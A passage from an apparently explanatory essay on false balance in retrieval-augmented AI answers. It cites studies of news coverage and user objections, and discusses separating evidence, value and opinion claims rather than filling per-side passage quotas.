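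Changing the number of passages per side may therefore help readers less than a plain sentence about the state of the evidence. However, Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a generator responds more to the number of passages than a television audience does to the number of guests in a debate.

Newspapers have largely stopped presenting the human role in climate change as an open question. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* examined 4,856 articles from 2005 to 2019 in five countries, and according to Lab Manager's *Majority of Climate Change News Coverage Now Accurate*, nine out of ten described that role accurately. A retrieval system that had to fill a quota for each side from those articles would work against this improvement, because it would search for the exceptions. False balance still occurs on newer subjects. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review of the evidence on the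 painkiller and autism, found it in coverage of a US government announcement in September 2025. That coverage presented the president's warnings and scientists' rebuttals as if they were equally sound.

Users of AI systems also object to false balance. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), the reasons people gave for disliking an AI answer included that it presented both sides as equally right when the evidence was uneven, and that it recommended a policy when the user wanted a neutral summary.

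Somebody has to weigh the evidence. Koehler could use a panel of economists who had already voted, but most questions have no such panel. A system could rely on a language model's judgement instead, but models are still unreliable at weighing evidence, and readers would find any bias in that judgement harder to notice than a missing passage.

A debated question can also contain claims of different kinds. Whether a ban on bottled water would reduce plastic waste depends on evidence, and an answer would mislead if it gave a well-supported estimate and a guess equal standing. Whether adults should be free to buy it anyway depends on values, and a count of experts does little to settle it. How many residents want a ban is a matter of opinion, which a survey measures better than any collection of texts. One quota for the whole question can't suit all three. A system could instead include each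 distinct argument in the context, whichever side it supports, and have the generator state how strong the evidence is for each argument's factual claims.
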